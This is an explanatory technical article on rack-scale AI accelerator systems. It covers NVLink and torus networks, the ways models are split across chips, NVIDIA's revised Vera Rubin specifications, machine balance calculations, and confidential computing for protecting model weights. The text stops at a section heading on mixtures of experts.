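# Rack-scale AI hardware: interconnect bandwidth and confidential computing for frontier models

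## What a rack-scale AI system is

A rack-scale AI system is a cabinet in which dozens of accelerators share one fast network. Accelerators are chips built for the matrix arithmetic of AI. The best known are NVIDIA's graphics processors (GPUs). Google builds its own, called TPUs, and Amazon builds Trainium. Companies use these racks to train and run frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. The network's speed limits how much of the chips' computing capacity a model can use. The newest racks also include hardware meant to hide a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, from whoever operates the machine.

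### Why one accelerator is not enough

Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is a good example because anyone can download its weights. When it was released in July 2026, it was the largest open model by parameter count, according to the Beijing government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026). Moonshot's model card on Hugging Face, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights, most of them at four bits each. The files total about 1.56 TB, according to the chipmaker AMD (2026). AMD's MI355X accelerator has 288 GiB of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory in the chip's package that holds weights and working data. Six of these accelerators could hold the weights but little else, and AMD used eight.

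Kimi K3 is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each token (a word or a piece of one) passes through only a few of many sub-networks, called experts. A small router picks 16 of the 896 experts in each mixture-of-experts layer, so the model uses about 104 billion parameters for each token. This takes much less arithmetic than using every expert, but it doesn't save memory, because all the experts have to stay loaded in case the next token needs different ones.

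In AMD's accounting, each of the eight chips holds 191 GiB of weights, slightly more than an eighth of the total because every chip keeps its own copy of some smaller matrices. One conversation of a million tokens adds 14 GiB per chip, which leaves about 83 GiB for working buffers and everything else. But *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the vLLM project, which makes a widely used open-source program for serving models, says the model "can barely fit" in an eight-GPU server of NVIDIA's B300 generation and needs at least 16 of the smaller B200s. Serving a model well takes far more hardware than loading it. Moonshot itself recommends systems of 64 or more accelerators, as SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model* records.

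Training needs even more memory. The online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, in *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training*, counts ten bytes per parameter for a common set-up: two for the weight and eight for the two running averages kept by Adam, a standard training algorithm. A model of 2.8 trillion parameters would therefore need 28 TB, the capacity of nearly a hundred accelerators with 288 GB each, without counting intermediate results. A single chip would also be too slow. The training run in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) used 6,144 GPUs for 21.9 days, which would have taken one GPU about 368 years at the same rate.

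So developers split the model, the data or both into pieces, which then have to exchange results. Depending on the split, the pieces may exchange activations (the intermediate results that one layer passes to the next), gradients (the corrections to each weight computed during training), tokens on their way to an expert, or the weights themselves.

### The parts of the rack

NVIDIA's GB300 NVL72 is a typical current rack. *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (2026) describes it as a cabinet with 18 compute trays and 9 switch trays. Each compute tray has two host CPUs and four GPUs with their own HBM. The CPUs run the operating system, prepare data and launch work on the GPUs. Each switch tray has two switch chips, for a total of 18 in the rack. Every GPU has 18 ports, one for each switch chip, so it can reach any other GPU through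 a single switch chip.

These links and switches make up NVLink, NVIDIA's scale-up network. "Scale-up" means making one machine bigger, and the accelerators that share a scale-up network form a scale-up domain. The scale-out network is the slower Ethernet or InfiniBand network that joins racks together, and the compute trays connect to it through network cards. NVIDIA's description of the newer Vera Rubin rack also includes a data processing unit, a chip that runs networking, storage and security services for the operator separately from the host processors.

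Packing this much hardware into one cabinet produces more heat than air can easily remove, so water runs through the trays, entering at 45°C in NVIDIA's designs. During training, thousands of chips switch between computing and communicating at the same moment, so a site's power draw can swing by megawatts. NVIDIA has put energy storage in the Vera Rubin rack to smooth these swings.

### From one memory to another

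Suppose a GPU in this rack has just finished a layer of Kimi K3 for 8,192 tokens, and a neighbouring GPU needs the result. The model represents each token between layers as 7,168 numbers. At two bytes per number, the result takes up 117 MB in the first GPU's HBM.

The data moves from HBM across the chip to its edge, where circuits turn wide, slow on-chip signals into very fast ones on pairs of copper wires. A switch chip forwards the signals to the other GPU, which recovers the bits and writes them to its own HBM. At the link's peak rate of 900 GB/s in each direction, the transfer takes about 0.13 milliseconds. Software can also skip the explicit copy, because a program on any of the 72 GPUs can directly read any byte of HBM in the rack (Finn, *NVLink, NVSwitch, and all that*, 2026).

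If the destination is in another rack, the data goes from the GPU to a network card, which splits it into packets. Scale-out switches carry the packets to a card in the other rack, which passes them to the destination GPU. The Beam cluster had 400 gigabits per second (50 GB/s) per GPU for this route, so the same 117 MB takes at least 2.3 milliseconds, 18 times as long.

At 200 gigabits per second, the fast network can run only about one metre over a plain copper pair. Optical links reach much further, but Finn estimates that they use four to five times as much energy per bit, which leaves less power and cooling for computing. These limits currently keep most scale-up domains inside one cabinet.

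### Collective operations

Most of the traffic between accelerators working on one model consists of collective operations, in which a whole group exchanges data. The table shows the main ones on four accelerators, A to D. The definitions come from the University of Washington's *14 Collectives* and *CS336 Lecture 7*, with all-to-all added.

| Operation | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcast | A holds 5 | All four hold 5 |
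| Reduce | A, B, C and D hold 1, 2, 3 and 4 | A holds the sum, 10 |
| All-reduce | A, B, C and D hold 1, 2, 3 and 4 | All four hold 10 |
| All-gather | A, B, C and D hold 1, 2, 3 and 4 | All four hold the list 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Reduce-scatter | Each holds a list of four numbers | A holds the sum of the first entries, B of the second, and so on |
| All-to-all | Each holds four parcels, one per accelerator | Each holds the four parcels meant for it |

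An all-reduce gives the same result as a reduce-scatter followed by an all-gather. For Kimi K3, the vLLM team split an all-reduce into these two steps so that each GPU could work on only its own share of the tokens between them. The new sequence moved less data in theory, but it was no faster with NVIDIA's standard library at those message sizes. The team got a speedup only after writing its own routines, which ran 1.7 to 4.5 times faster than the library's.

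Since 2022, NVIDIA's switch chips have been able to do the addition in an all-reduce. Each GPU sends its numbers to the switch once and receives the sum once, which halves the data it has to move.

### Four ways to split a model

A language model is a stack of layers, and each layer multiplies its input by large matrices. A model with 40 layers might be trained on four accelerators.

**Data parallelism** gives each accelerator a complete copy of the model and a quarter of the training examples. Each computes its own gradients, an all-reduce combines them, and all four copies make the same update. The all-reduce can run while the chips compute gradients for other layers. The drawback is that every chip must hold the whole model. A common variant, fully sharded data parallelism, avoids this by permanently storing only a quarter of every layer on each chip. An all-gather assembles each layer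 just before the chips need it.

**Tensor parallelism** splits each layer's matrices across accelerators. Suppose a layer multiplies its input X by a matrix V, applies a simple function f to each number, and multiplies the result by a second matrix W. With four accelerators, tensor parallelism cuts V into four blocks of columns and W into four blocks of rows, and gives accelerator i the blocks Vᵢ and Wᵢ. Accelerator i computes Yᵢ = f(XVᵢ)Wᵢ, and the layer's output is Y₁ + Y₂ + Y₃ + Y₄. An all-reduce computes this sum. The next layer cannot start without it, so the accelerators wait on the network in every layer. Tensor parallelism therefore needs the fastest links available.

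**Pipeline parallelism** puts layers 1 to 10 on the first accelerator, 11 to 20 on the second, and so on. Only activations and their gradients pass from one chip to the next, so traffic is light. But with four chips and a single batch, three chips are always idle. Engineers therefore split the batch into parts that follow one another through the stages. With four parts, a forward pass takes seven steps and each chip works in four of them; with 32 parts, each chip works in 32 of 35 steps. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, calls the idle gaps "bubbles", and its team's training software does not use pipelining.

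**Expert parallelism** spreads the experts in a mixture-of-experts model across accelerators. Suppose each layer has eight experts, two on each of four accelerators, and the router picks two experts for each token. NVIDIA's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) divides the work into four stages: route, dispatch, compute and combine. The router picks the experts, an all-to-all exchange sends the tokens to them, the experts process the tokens, and a second all-to-all returns the results. If the router spreads tokens evenly, three quarters of the dispatches go to a different accelerator from the one where the token started. An uneven spread overloads some accelerators and leaves others idle.

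Tensor parallelism could split the experts too, but it would cut matrices that are already small into even smaller pieces, which GPUs process inefficiently. AMD did this with Kimi K3 on its eight chips, where getting the model running was a higher priority than speed.

Large training runs usually combine several of these methods. The rule of thumb in *CS336 Lecture 7* is to use tensor parallelism within a server, where links are fast, and data or pipeline parallelism between servers.

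### Prefill, decode and the KV cache

Inference, or running a trained model, has two phases. In prefill, the system processes the prompt's tokens together, which keeps the arithmetic units busy. In decode, it generates the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. Each decode step rereads weights from memory but does relatively little arithmetic with them, so memory bandwidth tends to limit decode speed.

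Both phases rely on attention, the mechanism by which a token uses information from earlier ones. The model computes the data attention needs about each token and keeps it in the KV ("key-value") cache, so that later steps don't have to recompute it. In most models the cache grows in every layer as the text gets longer, but in Kimi K3 it grows in only 24 of the 93 layers. Each of those 24 layers stores 576 numbers per token, so at one byte per number a million-token context takes 14.5 GB.

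In AMD's tensor-parallel arrangement, each of the eight GPUs keeps a full copy of the KV cache, so fewer conversations fit in memory. According to the vLLM team, tensor parallelism answers each user quickly but serves few at once, while expert parallelism across many GPUs serves more users but can slow each one's output when the network can't keep up. For heavy traffic, the team also runs prefill and decode on separate machines, for instance with eight GPUs for prefill and 16 for decode. The KV cache then has to cross the network before the prefill machine can hand a request over for decoding.

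### From eight GPUs to seventy-two

NVIDIA introduced NVLink in 2016. Its DGX-1 server that year held eight GPUs with four links each, too few to connect every pair directly, so some transfers took two hops. In 2018 NVIDIA put switch chips between the GPUs, which let any pair in the 16-GPU DGX-2 communicate at full speed. But eight GPUs remained the usual domain size until 2024, when the GB200 NVL72 joined 72 Blackwell GPUs in one rack. Google wires 64 TPUs directly to one another in a cube, without switches, and AMD planned a 72-GPU rack called Helios for the second half of 2026.

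With eight-GPU servers, any group of more than eight GPUs has to use the slower network between servers. This slows mixture-of-experts models most. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* reports that in a model like DeepSeek-V3, whose experts span several servers, unoptimized all-to-all exchanges can take up to 60% of training time. In a 72-GPU domain, a group of 64 GPUs can communicate entirely over NVLink. Other delays remain, such as the time host processors take to launch each small piece of work.

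It is hard to tell how much the larger domain improves performance by itself. NVIDIA reports a 50-fold increase in inference performance per watt for mixtures of experts from its Hopper to its Blackwell generation, but it also changed the chips, doubled the NVLink bandwidth and added new serving software. Eight-GPU servers are still in use. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) describes a cluster of them with current B300 GPUs and cautions against comparing its results directly with measurements from 72-GPU racks.

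Operators now buy, cool and repair a rack as one machine, and a fault in the shared network can affect all 72 GPUs. NVIDIA says Vera Rubin racks can reroute traffic around a failed switch and keep running while a technician replaces a switch tray. A compute tray still has to go offline for service.

### When someone else owns the machine

Few developers own all the machines that run their models. Many rent them from cloud companies, whose staff control the host software and have physical access to the hardware. A developer can encrypt the weights on disk and on the way to the data centre. But the accelerator has to compute with the unencrypted weights, because no method of computing on encrypted ones is fast enough for a frontier model. The weights and the users' prompts are therefore readable inside a machine that belongs to someone else, and anyone who copies the weights from it has the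 model.

Confidential computing is an attempt to use hardware to protect data from the machine's operator while the data is in use. The data is processed in an isolated area called a trusted execution environment (TEE). Programs inside the TEE work on readable data, while the hardware stops outside software, including the operator's, from reading or altering it.

Attestation gives a remote developer evidence that such an environment is running. The hardware produces a signed statement of its identity, settings and loaded software. The developer checks the signature, compares the contents with the expected values, and releases the key that decrypts the model weights only if they match.

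NVIDIA says that Vera Rubin NVL72 extends a single trusted execution environment (TEE) across the CPUs, GPUs and links of a whole rack at close to normal speed. Its comparison of host processors lists confidential computing as supported on Vera but unavailable on Grace, the CPU in the earlier Blackwell racks. NVIDIA also supplies the reference values that its attestation service uses to check a machine, so developers still have to trust NVIDIA even if they no longer have to trust the operator.

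## Reading and comparing the specifications of current racks

A rack's specification sheet lists the peak rates of its chips, memory and links. Makers choose the units and conditions behind each figure, so figures that look comparable often aren't. NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72, the successor to the GB300 rack described above, is a good example, partly because NVIDIA lowered several of its figures in October 2026, when cloud companies already had racks running.

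The rack has 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera CPUs. The table gives the main figures for one GPU from NVIDIA's January 2026 launch article and from its product page as of November.

| Per GPU | January 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory capacity | 288 GB | 288 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 22 TB/s | 19.2 TB/s |
| NVLink bandwidth | 3.6 TB/s, both directions | 3 TB/s, both directions |
| Scale-out bandwidth | 1.6 Tb/s, one direction | 0.45 TB/s, both directions |
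| 4-bit arithmetic, "inference" | 50 PFLOPS | 50 PFLOPS |
| 4-bit arithmetic, "training" | 35 PFLOPS | 35 PFLOPS |

### Bits, bytes and directions

A lower-case b stands for bits and a capital B for bytes. A byte has eight bits, so the launch figure of 1.6 Tb/s for the scale-out network is 0.2 TB/s. The launch figure for NVLink, 3.6 TB/s, counts traffic in both directions, since a GPU was meant to send 1.8 TB/s while receiving another 1.8 TB/s. A transfer from one GPU to another gets only the one-way rate, so NVLink was nine times as fast as the scale-out network (1.8 against 0.2). Someone who converted the bits but forgot the directions would get 18, and someone who divided the printed numbers would get 2.25.

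According to the November figures, NVLink carries 1.5 TB/s each way, 6.7 times the scale-out network's 0.225 TB/s. The 117 MB layer result from the earlier Kimi K3 example would take at least 0.08 milliseconds to reach another GPU in the same rack and at least 0.52 milliseconds to reach one in another rack.

Memory bandwidth doesn't need to be halved this way, because reads and writes share the same pins. A Rubin GPU can read its own memory at 19.2 TB/s but a neighbouring GPU's at only 1.5 TB/s, about 13 times slower. Comparing the printed figures of 19.2 and 3 TB/s would make the gap look half as large.

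The gap between NVLink and the scale-out network narrowed partly because NVLink bandwidth was cut and partly because the scale-out figure rose, though that rise may only reflect a change in what NVIDIA counts. The increase is 200 Gb/s per GPU in each direction, or 800 Gb/s for a compute tray of four GPUs. This matches the rated speed of one BlueField-4, the data processing unit that handles storage and security services. If NVIDIA has started to include the BlueField-4, the network cards that carry the model's own traffic still run at 1.6 Tb/s per GPU, and the ratio of NVLink to scale-out bandwidth for a training run is 7.5.

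### The October revision

NVIDIA made the changes quietly, as Amir reported in *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware* (2026). A few days later, NVIDIA said the old figures were preliminary design targets and the new ones were what the system sustains in volume production, according to *Nvidia quebra o silêncio sobre specs do Vera Rubin* (2026), a news report from the Brazilian outlet TecStudio. NVIDIA also said that outside benchmarks published over the preceding months had used the production specifications, so their results don't need revising. If that is right, the product page listed faster memory and links during those months than the tested machines had.

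The cut in memory bandwidth comes from a lower signalling speed. Each GPU has eight stacks of HBM4, the current generation of high-bandwidth memory, and each stack has 2,048 data pins. ServerNews' *NVIDIA скорректировала характеристики GPU Rubin, снизив пропускную способность HBM4 и NVLink* (2026), a Russian trade report, puts the final speed at 9.375 gigabits per second per pin, down from about 10.75. Multiplying 8 × 2,048 × 9.375 gives 153,600 gigabits per second, which is 19.2 TB/s at eight bits per byte. Checks like this are quick and catch a lot of errors, including in secondary sources that still carry the old numbers. In January, for example, the blog post *Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026) put Rubin's memory bandwidth at 2.74 times that of a GB300 GPU. With the revised figure, it is 2.4 times.

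NVIDIA cut specifications further in the HGX Rubin NVL8, a server with eight Rubin GPUs. According to ServerNews, its total memory bandwidth fell from 176 to 130 TB/s and its memory from 2.3 to 2 TB. That is about 16 TB/s and 250 GB per GPU, clearly less than a Rubin GPU has in the big rack. A buyer who sees "Rubin" in a cloud company's price list therefore needs to know which system the GPU is in.

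### Dense and sparse arithmetic

A PFLOPS is a million billion arithmetic operations per second. For NVFP4, NVIDIA's four-bit number format, the table lists 50 PFLOPS for "inference" and 35 for "training". The labels don't show the real difference, which is that the 50 is a sparse figure and the 35 is dense, according to footnotes on the NVIDIA product page.

A dense rate counts the multiplications and additions that the chip performs. A sparse rate also counts operations the chip can skip, typically because one of the numbers is zero. In the launch article, NVIDIA attributes Rubin's higher rate to "adaptive compression" in hardware. A model may get only part of the extra speed, depending on its data, so the dense figure is safer for planning, even for inference.

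Mixing compressed and dense rates also inflates comparisons between generations. The launch article lists Blackwell at 10 PFLOPS for both inference and training, which makes Rubin five times as fast for inference and 3.5 times as fast for training. The fivefold figure compares Rubin's compressed rate with Blackwell's dense rate. GB300 racks use a later version of the chip, Blackwell Ultra, which NVIDIA rates at 15 PFLOPS dense, so Rubin's dense rate is only 2.3 times that of the chips in those racks.

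*Vera Rubin NVL72* sensibly labels each number as a specification, an NVIDIA claim or a personal hypothesis, and classes the "1.6-5x" gain in arithmetic as a claim. NVIDIA's performance projections belong in the same category. The company projects that Vera Rubin will train a mixture-of-experts model with a quarter of the GPUs that GB200, the first Blackwell rack, needs. Peak dense arithmetic rose 3.5-fold, so the rest of a fourfold gain would have to come from keeping the chips busier or changing the number format. NVIDIA was already making this projection in January and kept it after cutting the NVLink figure by a sixth.

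### What the names and totals count

The number in a rack's name may count packages or dies. A die is a single piece of silicon, and a Rubin GPU has two compute dies in one package. In 2025 NVIDIA called its planned Vera Rubin rack NVL144, after its 144 dies. By January 2026 NVIDIA had renamed it NVL72, after its 72 packages, although the number of GPUs had not changed. NVL144 now refers to a later rack, Kyber, which is rumoured to have been delayed from 2027 to 2028 (Shilov, *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*, 2026).

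The product page also lists "Total NVIDIA + HBM4 Chips" as 12 for each GPU and 1,296 for the rack. Eight of the 12 are memory stacks. Regardless of these counts, software has to handle 72 devices with 288 GB of memory each.

Totals cause more trouble than names, because a total can combine components that run at very different speeds. NVIDIA counts GPU and CPU memory together as "fast memory", about 75 TB per rack, of which 54 TB is CPU memory. Each CPU reads its memory at up to 1.2 TB/s and serves two GPUs, so when both GPUs use that memory at once, each gets at most 0.6 TB/s. Each GPU's own HBM is 32 times as fast. CPU memory is a reasonable place for a KV cache that isn't needed immediately, but weights that every token uses should stay in HBM.

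Some of the largest totals describe a whole site. At Hot Chips 2026, NVIDIA presented the Rubin GPU alongside figures of 2 ZFLOPS (2,000,000 PFLOPS) and 800 PB/s of memory bandwidth, and ServeTheHome pointed out that these are for a 100-megawatt data centre. Dividing 2,000,000 PFLOPS by 50 PFLOPS per GPU gives 40,000 GPUs, the number on the product page. Each would have about 20 TB/s of memory bandwidth. This is closer to the revised figure than to the 22 TB/s NVIDIA was still advertising, although one rounded total is weak evidence of what NVIDIA knew.

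The rack's specifications omit power, but the site figure allows an estimate. Dividing 100 MW among 40,000 GPUs gives 2.5 kW per GPU, or 180 kW for a rack of 72. This is a planning average for a large site built to NVIDIA's design, and it may include cooling and networking outside the rack. ServerNews' *Supermicro начала поставки NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 с CDU на 1,8 МВт* (2026) gives a much higher number, 360 kW per rack, but that is the most that the server maker Supermicro's cooling system can handle, and the rack may draw less.

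### Machine balance

Peak arithmetic and peak bandwidth are more informative together than apart. Machine balance is the ratio between them:

machine balance = peak operations per second ÷ bytes per second over the network, one way

The result is in operations per byte. A program that does fewer operations for each byte it sends will wait for the network, even if everything else runs perfectly. The table uses dense arithmetic and one-way NVLink bandwidth. FP8 and BF16 use 8 and 16 bits per number, respectively.

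| GPU and format | Peak arithmetic | NVLink, one way | Operations per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell, NVFP4 | 10 PFLOPS | 0.9 TB/s | 11,100 |
| Rubin as announced, NVFP4 | 35 PFLOPS | 1.8 TB/s | 19,400 |
| Rubin as shipped, NVFP4 | 35 PFLOPS | 1.5 TB/s | 23,300 |
| Rubin as shipped, FP8 | 17.5 PFLOPS | 1.5 TB/s | 11,700 |
| Rubin as shipped, BF16 | 4 PFLOPS | 1.5 TB/s | 2,700 |

The balance for four-bit arithmetic more than doubled from Blackwell to Rubin. It rose 40% from Blackwell Ultra, whose balance is about 16,700. A good part of this increase comes from the October revision, in which NVIDIA cut the bandwidth but left the arithmetic rate unchanged. A training run that still uses BF16 needs only about a ninth as many operations per byte to keep a Rubin GPU busy, because the GPU does BF16 arithmetic much more slowly.

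Suppose a GPU sends one token, as 7,168 numbers of two bytes each, to an expert on another GPU. The expert has 44 million weights and does two operations with each, a multiplication and an addition. At peak rates on Blackwell, the transfer takes 15.9 nanoseconds and the arithmetic 8.8, or 24.7 in total. On Rubin they take 9.6 and 2.5, or 12.1 in total. The new chip has 3.5 times the arithmetic speed but finishes this step only twice as fast, and the network's share of the time has grown from 64% to 79%. (No real program reaches these peaks, and the example leaves out the return trip.)

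Software can hide some of the transfer time by computing on one group of tokens while sending another. Here that cuts the time per token on Rubin to 9.6 nanoseconds at best, because the transfer still takes longer than the arithmetic. The program can cut it further only by sending less data. Using one byte per number halves the transfer time to 4.8 nanoseconds, which is still nearly twice as long as the arithmetic.

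For other kinds of traffic, larger batches can offset a higher machine balance. In fully sharded data parallelism, for example, a GPU can use the weights it collects for every token in its batch. If each weight arrives as two bytes and takes part in two operations per token, a forward pass does one operation per byte for each token in the batch. A Rubin GPU would then need a batch of about 23,300 tokens to avoid waiting for weights, compared with 11,100 for a Blackwell GPU. Larger batches don't help in the expert example, because each token brings its own bytes.

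Machine balance doesn't account for latency, the delay before the first byte arrives, and NVIDIA's table doesn't list it. Latency hardly matters for large transfers, but when a model generates text, GPUs exchange many small messages, and this fixed delay can be longer than the time it takes to transfer the bytes.

### Switched and torus networks

Bandwidth per chip also doesn't indicate how the chips are connected. In a switched network like NVLink, which NVIDIA calls an all-to-all topology, a GPU can use its full 1.5 TB/s to send to any of the other GPUs, as long as the GPUs aren't all sending to the same one.

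A torus connects chips in a grid without switches. Each chip has direct links to its nearest neighbours, and the links at the edges wrap around to the opposite side, so every chip in a three-dimensional torus has six neighbours. Data for a distant chip has to pass through the chips in between. Google connects its TPUs in a three-dimensional torus built from 64-chip cubes.

In a 4 × 4 × 4 torus of 64 accelerators, each with 1.5 TB/s of outgoing bandwidth, each of a chip's six links carries 0.25 TB/s in each direction. Along one dimension, the four chips in a ring, counting the sender, are 0, 1, 2 and 1 steps from the sender, an average of one. Over three dimensions, the average message crosses about three links, so it uses about three times its size in link capacity. In an all-to-all exchange, each chip can therefore send only about 0.5 TB/s of its own data, a third of what it could send through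 switches.

Both networks have 64 chips with 3 TB/s of two-way bandwidth each, so a maker could list both as 192 TB/s on a specification sheet. Bisection bandwidth, the rate at which one half of the chips can send to the other half, is a better figure to ask for. It is 48 TB/s for the switched network (32 chips × 1.5 TB/s) and 8 TB/s for the torus. The torus figure is the combined one-way capacity of the 32 links crossed by a cut through the middle, which passes through 16 rings and cuts each one twice because the rings wrap around.

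The bandwidth penalty grows with the size of the torus. In an 8 × 8 × 8 torus of 512 chips, the average message crosses six links, so an all-to-all exchange runs at a sixth of the rated bandwidth.

A torus carries some traffic with no penalty. A common way to do an all-reduce is to pass partial sums around a ring, so that each chip exchanges data only with its neighbours, and a torus can run several such rings at once at full speed. Pipeline parallelism also suits a torus, since each stage sends only to the next. Expert parallelism suits it worst, because the router can send a token to any chip. A torus is easier to enlarge than a one-hop switched network, because a new chip needs only its six links, while the switched network can grow only until its switch chips run out of ports.

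Makers have used both torus and switched networks. Amazon wired the 64 Trainium2 chips in its largest server as a torus, then adopted switches for Trainium3. Huawei uses switches to join the 384 Ascend chips in its CloudMatrix 384, which fills several cabinets. AMD chose switches for Helios, its first 72-GPU rack.

### Vera Rubin, GB300 and Helios compared

Helios is the closest match to Vera Rubin NVL72. The table puts both beside the GB300 rack, with all bandwidths converted to one direction.

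| | GB300 NVL72 | Vera Rubin NVL72 | AMD Helios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators in the domain | 72 | 72 | 72 |
| Scale-up bandwidth per chip, one way | 0.9 TB/s | 1.5 TB/s | 1.8 TB/s (design target) |
| Topology | Switched, one hop | Switched, one hop | Switched Ethernet, one hop |
| HBM in the rack | 20.7 TB | 20.7 TB | Up to 31 TB |
| Status | In service | In volume production | Planned for the second half of 2026 |

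AMD's *Resilient Scale-Up Networking Built for Production AI* (2026) gives the Helios rack's scale-up bandwidth as "up to 260 TB/s". That is 3.6 TB/s for each of the 72 GPUs, or 1.8 TB/s each way if AMD, like NVIDIA, counts both directions. NVIDIA gave the same figure for Vera Rubin until October. AMD now appears to be 20% ahead, but this compares AMD's design target with the bandwidth NVIDIA says it can sustain in production, and NVIDIA's own target turned out to be 20% too high. The comparison will be more reliable once customers have measured a Helios rack.

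AMD's advantage in memory is larger, with about 430 GB per GPU against 288 GB. Four of its MI455X accelerators could hold the weights of Kimi K3, which would take six Rubin GPUs. Each AMD GPU also has 18 connections spread over different switch trays, so the rack can keep working when one fails. Operators can divide the 72 GPUs into smaller groups, which AMD calls vPods, and run separate jobs in them. A customer who rents a vPod gets a smaller scale-up domain than the specification sheet lists, so the contract should state the vPod's size.

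Vera Rubin reached customers in stages. By July 2026, racks were running at CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and Oracle, as Mitchell reported in *NVIDIA ramps up Vera Rubin AI system for cloud giants* (2026). NVIDIA says that CoreWeave was the first AI cloud company to get one working and validated, after months of joint engineering. Supermicro announced its first shipments at the end of September. NVIDIA told the press in late October that the rack was in full production, and its product page described it that way in November.

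CoreWeave also published the first measurements from a working rack. Running the open model DeepSeek-R1, the rack produced ten times as many tokens per second per megawatt as the Grace Blackwell NVL72. This is better evidence than a projection, but CoreWeave is not an independent tester, because it sells time on these machines and helped NVIDIA bring them up. By October NVIDIA was citing 30 times the performance per watt of GB300, based on third-party benchmarks of AI agents, and it pointed buyers to results from SemiAnalysis and the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Both gains are larger than any on the specification sheet, where no rate rises more than fivefold. They depend on the model, the software and how quickly each user must get an answer, so a buyer with a different workload can expect a different result.

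## Fitting a training run to the available bandwidth

Machine balance, the ratio of peak arithmetic to network bandwidth, describes the hardware. A training run has a similar ratio of its own, and comparing the two shows whether the network will hold the chips back. The procedure has four steps:

1. Count the operations that one accelerator performs in a layer or a training step.
2. Count the bytes it has to send to other accelerators in the same period.
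3. Divide operations by bytes, and compare the result with the machine balance of the network that carries the bytes.
4. If the result is below the balance, the network is the limit. Split the model differently, send fewer bytes, or accept some idle time.

A Rubin GPU doing four-bit arithmetic can perform 23,300 operations in the time it takes to move one byte over NVLink (19,400 at the launch figures). Over the scale-out network, the number rises to about 175,000 if the network cards that carry the model's traffic run at 0.2 TB/s per GPU.

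### Tensor parallelism

A model with hidden size d represents each token as d numbers between layers. In a standard layer, the attention part has about 4d² weights and the feed-forward part about 8d². Each of these 12d² weights takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, so the forward pass through the layer takes about 24d² operations per token. If t accelerators split the layer evenly, each does about 24d²/t of them.

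Tensor parallelism needs an all-reduce after each of the two parts, and each all-reduce sums d numbers per token. In each half of an all-reduce, the reduce-scatter and the all-gather, an accelerator sends (t − 1)/t of the data. At b bytes per number, that makes 4(t − 1)db/t bytes per layer. Accelerators can't do it with less unless the network does some of the adding, as Erdil and Schneider-Joseph show in *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (2024). Dividing operations by bytes gives

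operations per byte = 6d / ((t − 1)b)

The number of tokens cancels out, so a larger batch doesn't help. For a large model with d = 16,384, eight accelerators and two bytes per number, the ratio is about 7,000. At peak speed on Rubin GPUs, the exchange would take 3.3 times as long as the arithmetic, and the GPUs would spend 77% of the forward pass waiting. The backward pass does twice the arithmetic for the same exchange, which raises the ratio for the whole step to about 10,500, still less than half the balance.

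Tensor parallelism across two GPUs instead of eight would give 49,000 operations per byte, well above the balance, while 64 GPUs would give only 780. So a 72-GPU domain doesn't make 72-way tensor parallelism a good idea. Over the scale-out network, even the eight-way exchange would take 25 times as long as the arithmetic.

These figures depend on the number format. In BF16, Rubin's balance is only 2,700, and the eight-way exchange takes 38% as long as the arithmetic. A split that works well in 16-bit training may stop working well when a team moves to four-bit.

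### Overlap and addition inside the switch

Overlap, or computing on some tokens while sending others, would by itself raise the GPUs' speed in the example only from 23% to 30% of peak, because sending takes much longer than computing. It also needs extra memory for buffers.

NVIDIA's switches can add the GPUs' numbers together using a feature called SHARP, which programs access through NCCL, NVIDIA's communication library. Each GPU then sends its d numbers only once, so the ratio becomes 12d/(tb). With eight GPUs this cuts the bytes sent by 43%, and the saving approaches half as the group grows. NVIDIA rates the switches in a Vera Rubin rack at 130 trillion eight-bit operations per second. At the launch link speeds, that is one addition for every byte the 72 GPUs can send, so the switches should be able to add the numbers as fast as they arrive.

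The table applies both formulas to the example, for a forward pass at Rubin's peak speeds.

| Arithmetic | Bytes per number sent | Addition in the switch | Operations per byte | Exchange time ÷ arithmetic time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVFP4 | 2 | No | 7,000 | 3.3 |
| NVFP4 | 2 | Yes | 12,300 | 1.9 |
| NVFP4 | 1 | Yes | 24,600 | 0.95 |
| FP8 | 2 | No | 7,000 | 1.7 |
| FP8 | 2 | Yes | 12,300 | 0.95 |
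| BF16 | 2 | No | 7,000 | 0.38 |

Wherever the last column is below 1, perfect overlap could hide the exchange completely. Four-bit training falls below 1 only if the exchange also uses one-byte numbers, and summing at such low precision may reduce accuracy.

### Data parallelism and the largest useful batch

In data parallelism, the model copies exchange gradients once per step. Suppose the model has N weights and each copy processes T tokens per step. The forward pass costs 2N operations per token and the backward pass 4N, for a total of 6NT. With many copies, the all-reduce makes each one send about 2Nb bytes. The ratio is

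operations per byte = 6NT / 2Nb = 3T / b

This time only the number of tokens matters. The size of the model cancels out, and so does the number of accelerators per copy, as long as they share both the arithmetic and the sending equally. To reach the scale-out balance of 175,000 with two-byte gradients, each copy needs about 117,000 tokens per step. If a copy fills a 72-GPU rack, that is about 1,600 tokens per GPU, which sounds easy. In BF16, about 13,000 tokens per copy would be enough.

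But all copies share one batch, which can't usefully grow without limit. A larger batch gives a more accurate estimate of the gradient, but past some point the extra accuracy hardly improves the step. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use a formula from McCandlish and colleagues: a step with batch size B achieves 1/(1 + B₀/B) of the greatest possible improvement. B₀, the critical batch size, depends on the model and rises during training. A batch of B₀ tokens achieves half the possible improvement, and a batch of 10B₀ tokens achieves 91%, so most of the additional data and computing is wasted.

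The number of copies that can run without waiting for gradients is at most the largest useful batch divided by T. With a batch of four million tokens, the limit is 34 copies, or about 2,400 GPUs at one rack per copy. A developer with 10,000 GPUs could spread each copy over more racks, which adds other traffic, or run more copies with fewer tokens each and let them wait.

### Why mixtures of experts need more tokens

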